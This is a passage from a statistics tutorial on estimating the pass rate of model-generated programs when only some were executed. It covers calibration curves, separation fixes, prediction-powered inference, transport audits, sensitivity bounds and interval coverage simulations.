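4. For each unexecuted program, draw a pass or a failure with that probability.
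5. Add the passes drawn to the 28 observed ones and divide by 400.
6. Repeat several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Step 2 is essential. An evaluator who fits the curve once and repeats only steps 3 to 5 gets an interval based on the standard error of 0.024. Leaving out step 4 matters much less here (the difference between 0.097 and 0.100), but it matters more when few programs remain unexecuted. The 28 observed passes stay fixed in step 5 because they are already known. If the executed sample contains several programs per task, step 1 should draw whole tasks, as in the cluster bootstrap.

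Landesberg and Narayan compared this kind of refitting with a shortcut that drops one fold of the labels at a time and measures how much the estimate moves. The shortcut's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 70% to 89% of the time. They reached about 95% by refitting the curve in each of 2,000 resamples and also correcting for its average error on the labelled answers. Because the improvement reflects both changes, it does not show how well refitting would do alone.

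### When the slope runs to infinity

Suppose instead that 12 of the 40 executed programs had scored 0.4 and all failed, while the other 28 had scored 0.8 and all passed. Statisticians call this *separation*. Making a curve centred between the two scores steeper always increases the likelihood, because it brings p(0.4) closer to 0 and p(0.8) closer to 1, so no finite slope maximizes the likelihood.

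Software still tends to return a slope. Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, explain that the fitting routine may reach its iteration limit or stop at a point that is not the maximum. As a result, different programs can report quite different slopes for the same data.

The bootstrap does not reveal the problem. Every resample that contains both groups is also separated, so each refitted curve predicts essentially 0 at the low score and 1 at the high score. The interval shrinks to a point, as it does for a sample in which every program passes. But by the Clopper–Pearson limits, the pass rate could be as high as 26% at the low score, where all 12 programs failed, and as low as 88% at the high score, where all 28 passed.

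Separation can also occur in individual bootstrap resamples when the original data are not separated. In the original example, four low-scoring programs passed, and a resample omits all four with probability 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. The slope is then infinite, although the predictions still have sensible limits of 0 at the low score and the resampled pass rate at the high one. Discarding such resamples would distort the bootstrap interval. Van Smeden and colleagues warn of the same problem in simulation studies, where discarding separated data sets removes a non-random subset, those with the strongest associations between predictor and outcome.

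A good score makes separation more likely because it places most passing programs above most failing ones. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, simulated models with ten predictors at sample sizes that a standard planning formula recommends. When the predictors sorted the outcomes very well, extreme fitted probabilities became common even though the software reported normal convergence.

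An evaluator could run more programs until the separation disappears. *Bring More Data!* shows in simulations that this works but is less efficient than applying a corrected fit to the original sample. The usual corrections keep the slope finite by pulling the curve away from 0 and 1.

**Platt's smoothed targets.** Platt devised his method in 2000 to turn the output of support vector machines, a type of classifier, into probabilities. In place of 1 and 0, it fits the curve to the targets

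(N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for passes and 1/(N₋ + 2) for failures

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of passes and failures. With 28 and 12, the targets are 29/30 and 1/14. In the separated example, the curve passes through exactly these two values, with a slope of about 14.8. Lin and colleagues prove that a finite optimum always exists with these targets. They also found that Platt's published pseudocode miscalculated the quantity it was meant to minimize, so a well-tested library is safer than a transcription of the original. Many later authors use "Platt scaling" for any logistic calibration curve, with or without the smoothed targets.

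**Firth's penalty.** Firth proposed a correction in 1993 that removes most of the small-sample bias in the coefficients. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, write its fitting equations as

Σ (y − p + h(½ − p)) = 0

Σ s(y − p + h(½ − p)) = 0

The weight h, called the leverage, measures how strongly a program influences its own fitted value. The extra term pulls each prediction towards one half. With two score levels, the result is the same as adding half a pass and half a failure to each group. In the separated example, the probabilities become 0.5/13 = 0.038 and 28.5/29 = 0.983.

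Firth's penalty reduces bias in the slope even without separation. Van Smeden and colleagues simulated data with 15 to 30 cases of the rarer outcome for each predictor. Ordinary maximum likelihood exaggerated the slope by 7.8% on average, while Firth's estimate had an average bias of 0.1%. An exaggerated slope pushes predicted probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

The penalty introduces a different bias by pulling the average prediction toward one half, the pass rate of the added data. In an example from Puhr and colleagues, 6 of 105 outcomes are positive, a rate of 5.71%, but the average prediction is 6.38%. For a strong coding model, the average prediction would be too low. If 39 of 40 programs pass, it would be about 0.95 instead of 0.975, according to a rough formula from the paper. Puhr and colleagues' simplest remedy is to keep Firth's slope and re-estimate the intercept so that the fitted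 probabilities again add up to the number of observed passes.

| Method | Original example: p(0.4), p(0.8) | Mean over unexecuted | Separated example: p(0.4), p(0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.400, 0.800 | 0.560 | 0, 1 (limits) |
| Platt's targets | 0.430, 0.788 | 0.573 | 0.071, 0.967 |
| Firth's penalty | 0.409, 0.790 | 0.562 | 0.038, 0.983 |
| Firth, intercept re-estimated | 0.416, 0.795 | 0.567 | 0.039, 0.983 |

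In the original example, the choice of method changes the estimate for the unexecuted programs by at most 0.013, small next to a standard error of 0.100. The choice matters more under separation, but even there a finite slope does not fix the bootstrap, because Firth's estimates vary little from one separated resample to the next. Puhr and colleagues and van Smeden and colleagues both use profile-likelihood intervals for Firth's coefficients. These intervals contain every coefficient value under which the data remain reasonably probable, so they can extend to very steep slopes.

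**Bayesian priors.** A prior distribution on the slope also rules out infinite values. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues, 2008) recommends a Cauchy distribution with centre 0 and scale 2.5 for the slope, because few real predictors change the log-odds by as much as 5 over their normal range. A change of 5 is enough to turn a 1% chance into an even one. The Cauchy distribution resembles a bell curve but has much heavier tails, so it allows an occasional very large effect. The difference of 1.79 in log-odds between the two groups of the original example is well within the range that is likely under this prior.

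The prior's effect depends on the units of the score. A slope of 4.48 for a similarity between 0 and 1 becomes 0.0448 if the same similarity runs from 0 to 100, as BLEU often does. Gelman and colleagues avoid this problem by first rescaling every continuous predictor to a standard deviation of 0.5. There is no agreement on the best default prior. Puhr and colleagues report that Greenland and Mansournia prefer a log-F(1,1) prior and do not apply it to the intercept, so that the average prediction still equals the observed rate.

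For a single score and a few dozen programs, Firth's fit with a re-estimated intercept seems a sensible choice for the curve. A Bayesian model is more convenient when the evaluator also needs an interval under separation. The evaluator can then use its posterior distribution in place of the refitted curves in steps 3 to 5 of the bootstrap.

### Isotonic regression and beta calibration

Unlike the logistic curve, which has a particular shape, isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of passing never falls as the score rises. It finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. The algorithm sorts the programs by score and merges neighbours whose outcomes are in the wrong order. Suppose five programs in ascending order of score have the outcomes fail, pass, fail, pass, pass. The second and third are in the wrong order, so each gets the average of the two,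 and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

The isotonic fit preserves the average of the executed sample, as the logistic curve does. But it gives probability 0 to the lowest program and 1 to the top two, based on only one or two outcomes each. Extreme values like these occur at any sample size if the lowest-scoring program fails and the highest-scoring one passes, although more data usually narrows the range of scores affected. Landesberg and Narayan use isotonic regression, but they have about 250 labels even when they label only 5% of their 4,961 prompts. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, chose Platt scaling over isotonic regression because they considered the risk of overfitting too high even with a few hundred generated functions.

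Beta calibration, which Kull, Silva Filho and Flach proposed in 2017, is less flexible than isotonic regression. It adds one parameter to the logistic curve:

log(p/(1 − p)) = c + u log s − v log(1 − s)

The non-negative parameters u and v let the curve bend differently near 0 and near 1. If the score is already a good probability, setting u = v = 1 and c = 0 leaves it unchanged, which a logistic curve in s cannot do.

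In the 400-program example, isotonic regression gives the same probabilities as the logistic curve, 0.4 and 0.8. Beta calibration has no unique solution, because it has three parameters and infinitely many of its curves pass through the two points. With 40 different scores the solution would be unique, but the third parameter would depend largely on the few programs near the ends of the range.

Harrell (2025), in *Bootstrap Confidence Limits for Bootstrap Overfitting-Corrected Model Performance*, compared a logistic calibration curve with more flexible ones on simulated samples of 200. Nominal 95% limits missed the true value 3.4% of the time around the logistic curve and 7.1% of the time around a locally smoothed curve. The flexible method did worst at very low and very high probabilities. Harrell notes that the simulation favoured the logistic curve because the true relation was logistic.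 With only 40 programs, though, the data can rarely show that another shape fits better, so the two-parameter logistic curve is the more cautious choice unless the evaluator has a specific reason to doubt it.

### Scores outside the executed range

Suppose some unexecuted programs scored 0.2, lower than any program the evaluator ran. The logistic curve gives them a probability of

1/(1 + e^(2.20 − 4.48 × 0.2)) ≈ 0.21

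This number comes from the two groups at 0.4 and 0.8 and the assumption that the log-odds continue along the same straight line. It is not based on any executed program with a score near 0.2.

Other curves fit the 40 outcomes equally well but give different predictions. Isotonic regression has no rule for scores below the lowest one observed, so software commonly extends the nearest step, which gives 0.4. A logistic curve can also use the log-odds of the score as its predictor instead of the score, as Spiess and colleagues do with model confidence. This curve also passes through 0.4 and 0.8 but predicts 0.20 at a score of 0.2. The two logistic curves differ more at the ends of the scale. At a score of 0, the original curve predicts 0.10 and the alternative predicts 0. At a score of 1, they predict 0.91 and 1.

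Even if the original curve has the right shape, its value at 0.2 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.66. The log-odds at 0.2 equal 1.5 times those at 0.4 minus half those at 0.8, so the extrapolation magnifies the error of the smaller group. The bootstrap accounts for this sampling error but not for the possibility that the shape is wrong, because it fits the same formula to every resample.

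As a precaution, the evaluator can count how many unexecuted programs score below the lowest or above the highest executed one. If there are few, the evaluator can set their pass rate first to 0 and then to 1, and report how much the estimated overall pass rate changes. With 20 such programs in a batch of 400, it can change by at most 0.05. If there are many, running a handful of them is more useful than comparing curves.

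### Calibration and discrimination

A set of predictions is *calibrated* if programs with a predicted probability of 0.7 pass 70% of the time, and likewise for every other value. *Discrimination* is the ability to rank passing programs above failing ones. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen passing program scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. The example has 28 × 12 = 336 pairs of one passing and one failing program. The passing program scores higher in 144 pairs and ties in 168, so the AUC is (144 + 84)/336, or 0.68. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

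A logistic curve with a positive slope keeps the programs in the same order, so it can improve calibration but does not change the AUC. A common measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, sort the programs into bins by predicted probability, then average the absolute gap between mean prediction and actual pass rate across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of programs.

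ECE can be low even when the score is unrelated to the outcome. In that case, the fitted slope is close to zero, and every program receives roughly the overall pass rate as its predicted probability. All programs then fall into one bin, where the prediction and the pass rate agree. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse".

*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to predict, before a coding agent started work, whether it would find the files that needed changing. The agent succeeded in 94% of 499 tasks. The predictions had an ECE of only 0.015, but their AUC was 0.481, no better than guessing. Because the agent succeeded so often, a nearly constant prediction was enough to look well calibrated.

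The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Always predicting the overall rate r gives a score of r(1 − r), which serves as a baseline. The *skill score* is the fraction by which the predictions reduce this baseline. In the example, the baseline is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the fitted curve has a Brier score of 0.18, so its skill score is 0.14. The predictions by He and colleagues had a Brier score of 0.058, slightly worse than the baseline of about 0.056.

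The skill of 0.14 is probably too high, because it was measured on the same 40 programs used to fit the curve. Spiess and colleagues avoid this problem by predicting each fifth of their data with a curve fitted to the other four fifths. With 40 programs, each fifth contains only eight, so the result is noisy. When Spiess and colleagues varied the amount of data, they found that it can take more than 64 labelled programs for a fitted curve to achieve positive skill.

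A flat line at 0.70 has no discrimination, but its ECE on the 40 executed programs is zero, the same as the fitted curve's. The flat line doesn't adjust for the lower similarity scores of the other 360 programs, so it predicts a pass rate of 0.70 for them, while the fitted curve predicts 0.56.

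## What must hold for executed programs to stand in for unexecuted ones

The fitted curve gives a pass rate of 0.56 for the 360 unexecuted programs and 0.574 for the whole batch. Both figures apply the pass rates of executed programs to programs that nobody ran. Write S for a program's score, Y for its outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) and R for whether the evaluator ran it (1 if so, 0 if not). The curve carries over to the unexecuted programs if, at every score s,

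P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = 0)

The condition is that executed and unexecuted programs with equal scores pass equally often. When it holds, statisticians call the missing outcomes *missing at random*, even though the evaluator need not have chosen the programs at random. An evaluator who deliberately ran mostly high-scoring programs still meets the condition, provided that the choice among programs with the same score was unrelated to whether they would pass. If every program had the same chance of being run, whatever its score or outcome, the outcomes are *missing completely at random*, which a simple random sample guarantees.

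Estimating an average pass rate requires a slightly weaker condition. Landesberg and Narayan require only *transport*, meaning that the curve's errors average zero over the unexecuted programs. Errors at different scores may then cancel. If unexecuted programs passed at rates of 0.5 and 0.65, instead of the predicted 0.4 and 0.8, the curve would be wrong at both scores and still predict the right total of 201.6 passes.

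### How the condition fails

The condition fails when the reason a program could not run also affects whether it is correct. Suppose the evaluator could not install an obscure package. The model has probably seen few examples of that package, so it makes more mistakes when using it. Among programs that score 0.8, those that need the package are then less likely to pass than those that do not. If the test machine instead broke down partway through a shuffled list, the reason for the missing outcomes would be unrelated to correctness.

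If the unexecuted programs in the example passed at rates of 0.2 and 0.6, 20 percentage points below the executed programs at each score, then 216 × 0.2 + 144 × 0.6 = 129.6 of them would pass. Adding the 28 observed passes, the true rate for the batch would be 157.6/400 = 0.394, but the estimate from the curve would be 0.574.

The 40 observed outcomes would be the same whether or not the condition holds. A good fit, a high AUC or successful cross-validation on the executed programs is therefore no evidence that it holds.

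The evaluator can make the condition more plausible by adding the suspected reason, such as the number of outside packages a program imports, to the curve as a second predictor. Executed and unexecuted programs then need to pass equally often only when they have the same score and import the same number of packages. Landesberg and Narayan similarly add answer length, because model judges often favour long answers regardless of quality. However, 40 outcomes support very few extra predictors, and no regression can estimate the effect of the obscure package if no executed program uses it.

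### A shift in scores and a shift in the pass rate

Three quarters of the executed programs score 0.8, compared with two fifths of the unexecuted ones. If the pass rate at each score is the same in both groups, this difference is a *covariate shift*, and the curve allows for it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) handles covariate shift by weighting each observation by the frequency of its features in the target group divided by their frequency in the sample. Here an executed program with a score of 0.4 gets the weight 0.60/0.25 = 2.4, and one with a score of 0.8 gets 0.40/0.75 = 0.533. The weighted pass rate is (2.4 × 4 + 0.533 × 24)/40 = 0.56, the same as the curve's prediction.

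In a *label shift*, the pass rate differs between the executed and unexecuted programs, but the scores of passing programs have the same distribution in both groups, and so do the scores of failing programs. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of counting plankton in underwater images. The share of plankton among the photographed particles changed from one year to the next, but they assume the classifier's error rates on plankton and on other matter did not. Something similar could happen with generated code if the unexecuted programs came from harder tasks. More of them would be wrong, but correct programs would resemble their references as closely as correct programs do in the executed group, and the same would be true of wrong programs.

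The curve does not survive a label shift. By Bayes' rule, if θ is the overall pass rate, the odds of passing at score s are

P(pass | s)/P(fail | s) = [P(s | pass)/P(s | fail)] × θ/(1 − θ)

Under a label shift, the factor in square brackets stays fixed, so a change in the overall odds changes the odds at every score by the same factor. A logistic curve therefore keeps its slope but needs a new intercept.

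Suppose a different group of unexecuted programs has a pass rate of 0.40, and its passing and failing programs score 0.8 at the same rates as in the executed sample, 24 of 28 and 6 of 12 respectively. Then 0.4 × 24/28 + 0.6 × 6/12 = 64.3% of the new group score 0.8. The old curve predicts a pass rate of 0.357 × 0.4 + 0.643 × 0.8 = 0.657, which is 26 points too high.

If every combination of score and outcome can occur, the covariate-shift and label-shift assumptions can both hold only when nothing has shifted. The ratio of a combination's frequency among unexecuted programs to its frequency among executed ones depends only on the score under covariate shift, and only on the outcome under label shift. If both assumptions hold, the ratio must be the same for every combination, which means the two groups have the same distribution. An evaluator who suspects a shift therefore has to decide which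 kind is more believable, and the shift may well be a mix of both.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests recovers the true rate under a label shift. It needs a judge that accepts or rejects each program, which the evaluator can get by putting a threshold on the score. The judge's *sensitivity* q₁ is the share of passing programs that it accepts, and its *specificity* q₀ is the share of failing programs that it rejects. If the true pass rate of the unexecuted programs is θ, the judge accepts a share

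A = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (A + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge accepts programs that score 0.8. The executed sample gives q₁ = 24/28 = 0.857 and q₀ = 6/12 = 0.5. In the label-shift case above, the judge accepts 64.3% of the programs, and the formula returns (0.643 + 0.5 − 1)/0.357 = 0.40, which is the true rate.

The variance follows from seeing how much θ changes when each of the three estimated quantities changes slightly. Write J for q₀ + q₁ − 1. The derivatives of θ are 1/J with respect to A, (1 − θ)/J with respect to q₀, and −θ/J with respect to q₁. Each quantity is a proportion with a binomial variance. With M unexecuted programs, and N₊ passes and N₋ failures in the executed sample, the approximate variance is therefore

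[A(1 − A)/M + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/N₋ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/N₊] / J²

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for model judges. For small samples, they add one success and one failure to the counts behind q₀ and q₁, and adjust A similarly. They also shorten the interval by choosing how many labelled passes and failures to collect. An evaluator can hardly do this with unexecuted code, because the only way to learn whether a program passes is to run it.

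The correction gives a negative pass rate for the original batch. The judge accepts 40% of the 360 unexecuted programs, so the estimate is (0.4 + 0.5 − 1)/0.357 = −0.28. Under a pure label shift, the accepted share should lie between 50%, if every program fails, and 86%, if every program passes. The observed 40% is below this range, so a label shift alone does not naturally explain the low scores in this batch. But the specificity is estimated from only 12 failures, and the standard error of the pass-rate estimate is 0.52. With negative values excluded, the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 0.75.

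Dividing by J makes the correction unstable when the judge is close to guessing. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts passing and failing programs equally often. Landesberg and Narayan report an average J of 0.41 for judging chatbot answers but only 0.05 for judging whether code is correct. With a J of 0.05, equal error rates on passes and failures, a true pass rate of 0.5, and the same 28 passes and 12 failures for calibration, the standard error is 1.8, which is too large to be useful for a quantity between 0 and 1. If the judge were right 90% of the time on both kinds of program, the standard error would be 0.073, scarcely better than the 0.079 from running 40 randomly chosen programs and ignoring the judge.

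Lee and colleagues work out when correcting a judge's ratings gives an estimate with smaller large-sample variance than using the labelled outcomes alone. A judge that is equally accurate on passes and failures and can rate an unlimited number of programs must be right more than about 85% of the time, and the required accuracy rises as the pass rate moves away from one half. The main reason to use the correction is therefore that it resists label shift when a random sample is not available.

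### The difference estimator and prediction-powered inference

With a random sample the evaluator can use predictions without having to trust them. Let fᵢ be any prediction for program i, made without using the outcomes in the sample. The pass rate of a batch of N programs can then be split into two averages:

(1/N) Σ yᵢ = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

The average prediction requires no execution. The average error does, but a random sample of n programs estimates it without bias. Replacing the average error by its sample value gives the *difference estimator*:

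(average of f over the batch) + (average of y − f over the executed sample)

If the predictions are 0.1 too high on average, the sample errors average about −0.1, and adding that average to the predicted pass rate removes the excess. Bad predictions make the estimate noisier but do not bias it.

Angelopoulos and colleagues identify their estimator of a mean as this same difference estimator, and trace related methods in survey statistics to a 1976 paper and a 1992 textbook. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) extends the idea to quantities such as medians and regression coefficients, and to predictions from machine-learning models whose workings are unknown. For a mean, the usual version treats the n executed and M unexecuted programs as independent samples from an unlimited supply. It averages f over the M unexecuted programs and adds the average error from the n executed ones. Because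 the two averages are independent, their variances add:

σ²_f/M + σ²_(y−f)/n

Here σ²_f is the variance of the predictions and σ²_(y−f) is the variance of their errors. When M is large, the interval is narrow if the errors vary little from program to program.

*Revisiting inference after prediction* (Motwani and Witten, 2023) shows that PPI's intervals have the right coverage whatever the quality of the predictions. An earlier correction by Wang and colleagues needs much stronger conditions, such as a prediction model that perfectly captures how the average outcome depends on the features. But PPI's guarantee assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same population. The 40 executed programs in the example were not a random sample, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

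A second difficulty is that the predictions may come from a logistic curve fitted to the same 40 outcomes. The first fitting equation makes the errors on those outcomes sum to zero, so the correction is always zero. This does little harm with a random sample, because averaging the curve over the batch is then a form of difference estimator with only a small bias, even if the true relation is not S-shaped. With any other sample, a correction of zero is not evidence that the predictions are right for the unexecuted programs. Landesberg and Narayan compute each program's error from a curve fitted without that program, which makes the errors more realistic, but they still describe only executed programs.

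Plain PPI can also be less precise than ignoring the predictions. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore give the predictions a weight λ:

θ̂ = ȳ + λ(f̄_M − f̄_n)

Here ȳ is the pass rate of the executed sample, and f̄_M and f̄_n are the average predictions for the unexecuted and executed programs. Setting λ = 0 ignores the predictions, and λ = 1 gives plain PPI. If c is the covariance between outcome and prediction, the variance is

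(σ²_y − 2λc + λ²σ²_f)/n + λ²σ²_f/M

This is a quadratic in λ, and its minimum lies at

λ* = c/((1 + n/M)σ²_f)

Substituting this value back, with ρ for the correlation between outcome and prediction, gives the smallest possible variance:

(σ²_y/n) × (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/M))

The factor in brackets never exceeds 1, so with the best weight the predictions cannot make the estimate less precise. Plain PPI is less precise than the executed sample alone whenever λ* is below one half. However, the evaluator has to estimate λ* from the same few dozen outcomes, and the proof that tuning never reduces precision holds only in the limit of large samples.

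For a random sample, PPI is also better than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that PPI has lower large-sample variance for any yes-or-no judge that is better than chance but imperfect. With the best weight, PPI++ reaches the lowest variance attainable for such a judge. In their simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide.

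A comparison by Lee and colleagues shows that the estimators differ in what they require the executed and unexecuted programs to have in common. The difference estimator in this table uses the score itself as the prediction.

| Estimator | What must be the same in both groups | Estimate for the 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Executed pass rate | Overall pass rate | 0.70 |
| Calibration curve | Pass rate at each score | 0.56 |
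| Difference estimator | Average prediction error | 0.56 |
| Rogan–Gladen | Judge's error rates on passes and on failures | −0.28 |

### What a weak score adds to a random sample

The variance formula also shows how many runs a score can save. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) studied comparisons between translation systems, with human ratings in place of test outcomes. When unlabelled items are plentiful, an automatic metric saves a share of labels approximately equal to its squared correlation with the human ratings. The sign of the correlation does not matter, because λ can be negative for a metric that falls as quality rises.

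If the calibration curve were right for the whole batch of 400, its predictions would have a variance of 0.039 and the outcomes a variance of 0.245. The squared correlation between predictions and outcomes would then be 0.039/0.245, or 0.16. For 40 programs drawn at random, using the predictions would multiply the variance of the estimated pass rate by 0.84, making the 40 runs as informative as about 48 runs without predictions (40/0.84). That figure assumes an unlimited supply of unexecuted programs, and with only 360 it is nearer 47. The confidence interval would be about 8% narrower. For each run to provide twice as much information, the squared correlation would have to be 0.5.

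An evaluator who can still choose which programs to run can also use the score to draw them separately within each score level, in proportion to the number at that level. This removes the variation in how many high-scoring programs the sample contains. In the example, it reduces the variance by the same 16%. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines such groups with PPI and gives each group its own weight λ. Separate weights help when a judge is more reliable on some kinds of item than on others.

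The chances of selection need not be equal either. If program i had a known probability πᵢ of being run, dividing its error by πᵢ restores the balance:

(1/N) [Σ over the batch of fᵢ + Σ over executed programs of (yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ]

An evaluator could run more of the low-scoring programs, where the curve is based on the fewest outcomes, and still get an unbiased estimate, as long as every program has a nonzero chance of being selected.

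### Auditing the curve

When the original sample was not random, the evaluator can test the curve by running a random sample of the programs that the first round left out. Landesberg and Narayan call this a transport audit. The evaluator checks the *mean residual*, the average difference between outcome and prediction in the new sample, which also serves as the correction.

Suppose the evaluator draws 20 of the 360 unexecuted programs at random and does whatever is needed to make them run, such as installing packages or buying a licence. Of these, 12 score 0.4 and 8 score 0.8, so their mean prediction is 0.56, the same as for all 360. Three of the 12 and four of the 8 pass. The pass rate in the audit is 7/20 = 0.35, and the mean residual is 0.35 − 0.56 = −0.21. The corrected rate for the 360 programs is therefore

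0.56 − 0.21 = 0.35

The residuals have a standard deviation of 0.48, so the standard error is 0.48/√20 = 0.107. The 95% interval around 0.35 is roughly 0.14 to 0.56. The estimate for the whole batch falls from 0.574 to (28 + 126)/400 = 0.385, plus or minus about 0.19.

The interval from the curve alone was almost as wide, running from 0.36 to 0.76. Twenty random runs among the unexecuted programs gave about as much precision as the original 40 runs and the curve together, and they do not depend on transport. This is a strong reason to use at least some of the available runs on programs that are awkward to run.

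A mean residual of −0.21 could arise even if unexecuted programs pass as often as executed ones at equal scores, because the curve came from only 40 outcomes and may have been too high. Combining the audit's standard error of 0.107 with the curve's 0.097 gives a standard error of √(0.107² + 0.097²) ≈ 0.14 for the gap between them. The gap is about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The corrected estimate is valid whatever caused the curve's average error, because it removes that error.

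Passing an audit of this size would also be weak evidence, because with 20 programs an average error of 15 points could easily go unnoticed. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels for each group under test. When they had a model judge its own code, they found a mean residual of −0.065. If residuals vary as much as in the example, detecting an error that small would take about 200 programs. With a larger audit, one could also check the residuals separately at low and high scores, in case errors in opposite directions cancel in the average.

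The evaluator must draw the 20 programs before finding out how hard they are to run. Replacing a hard-to-run program with an easier one would turn the audit into another restricted sample. If 5 of the 20 still cannot run and 6 of the other 15 pass, the audit's pass rate lies between 6/20 and 11/20, before accounting for sampling error.

### Worst-case bounds and sensitivity analysis

Without an audit or an assumption, we can conclude very little from the outcomes. The batch's pass rate would be 28/400 = 0.07 if all 360 unexecuted programs failed and 388/400 = 0.97 if they all passed. These *worst-case bounds* involve no sampling error, because the 28 passes and 12 failures are facts about this batch. The gap between the bounds equals the unexecuted share of the batch, here 0.90, so they are informative only when nearly every program has been run.

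The bounds narrow under the mild assumption that unexecuted programs pass no more often than executed ones with the same score. An evaluator might assume this because, for instance, unusual packages make programs harder to write. The curve's estimate of 0.574 then becomes an upper bound, apart from its sampling error, and the lower bound stays at 0.07.

A *sensitivity analysis* assumes that transport fails by a stated amount and recalculates the estimate. The simplest version adds the same amount δ to the curve's prediction for every unexecuted program. These programs make up 90% of the batch, so the estimate becomes 0.574 + 0.9δ, as long as every adjusted probability stays between 0 and 1.

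| Shift δ for unexecuted programs | Batch pass rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | 0.664 | 0.49–0.84 |
| 0 | 0.574 | 0.40–0.75 |
| −0.10 | 0.484 | 0.31–0.66 |
| −0.20 | 0.394 | 0.22–0.57 |
| −0.30 | 0.304 | 0.13–0.48 |

The intervals cover sampling error for a given δ, but not uncertainty about δ. Starting from the decision is often easier. If the team needs a pass rate of at least 0.5, a shift of −0.09 is enough to bring the estimate below that level. The evaluator can then judge whether a 9-point gap between executed and unexecuted programs is plausible, and in this batch it seems entirely so.

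For scores near 0 or 1, shifting the odds is more convenient because it can't produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. Halving the odds of passing changes predictions of 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.25 and 0.667, and the batch estimate becomes 0.445. A label shift also multiplies the odds by a constant.

Some programs can never be run, perhaps because they need hardware that no longer exists or a service that has shut down. Their probability of being selected for an audit, πᵢ, is therefore zero, and the formula that divides by πᵢ is undefined for them. An expert or a model can read their code, but that gives another score, not an outcome. The missing-data condition remains an assumption for these programs, however well the curve performs on others.

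The evaluator can at least separate the programs that can never be run from those that could be. Suppose 60 of the 360 unexecuted programs can never be run, and a random audit of the other 300 puts their pass rate at 0.35. Those 300 contribute an estimated 105 passes to the 28 already observed. The estimate for the batch then ranges from 133/400 = 0.33, if none of the remaining 60 would pass, to 193/400 = 0.48, if all of them would. The audit's sampling error adds further uncertainty.

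## Simulations in which the true pass rate is known

An evaluator cannot check whether a confidence interval for a real batch contains the true pass rate, because most of the programs have never been run. In a simulation, researchers set the true rate, generate thousands of samples from it, compute an interval from each, and count how many intervals contain the true rate. This measures the method's coverage, and the result applies to real batches if their outcomes arise in roughly the way the simulation assumes.

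### Independent outcomes

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 sets of pass/fail outcomes at each of four sample sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100), 80,000 data sets in all. They computed normal-approximation, bootstrap, Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and uniform-prior Bayesian intervals for each data set at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%. Each bootstrap interval used 10,000 resamples. When they repeated the experiment five times with new random numbers, the standard errors of the coverage figures were about 0.1 percentage points or less.

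The normal and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their stated coverage in small samples. Even with 100 outcomes, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Other methods also reached the same coverage as these two with narrower intervals. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the stated level at every sample size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

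Much of the shortfall comes from samples in which all N programs pass or all fail. In those samples the normal and bootstrap intervals shrink to a point and miss the true rate. If the true rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, every number of passes from 0 to N has the same probability, 1/(N + 1), so the probability of such a sample is 2/(N + 1). That is 50% for samples of 3, 18% for samples of 10, 6.5% for samples of 30 and 2% for samples of 100. At N = 100, these samples account for nearly 2 of the 2.5 percentage points by which the normal interval falls short.

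The set-up also favours the Bayesian interval. That interval always contains 95% of the posterior probability, so its average coverage must be 95% when the true rates come from the prior it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with true rates concentrated around 1/2, 5/6 or 1/6, and with rates fixed at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. The mismatched prior made the Bayesian intervals too wide in small samples, but the excess width soon disappeared as the samples grew.

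### Why another simulation favours the bootstrap

Engineers at Indeed judged the bootstrap more favourably after simulating a classifier that assigns one of four labels and is right 70% of the time. In 2,000 trials at each sample size, the 95% bootstrap interval covered the true accuracy 95.2% of the time with 100 inputs, 96.0% with 200 and 95.2% with 400. These figures have a standard error of about 0.5 points, so none clearly differs from 95%.

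The two results are compatible, because coverage depends on both the sample size and the true rate. For independent programs, the binomial distribution gives the exact coverage of the nominal 95% intervals:

| True pass rate | Normal, 40 programs | Wilson, 40 programs | Normal, 100 programs | Wilson, 100 programs |
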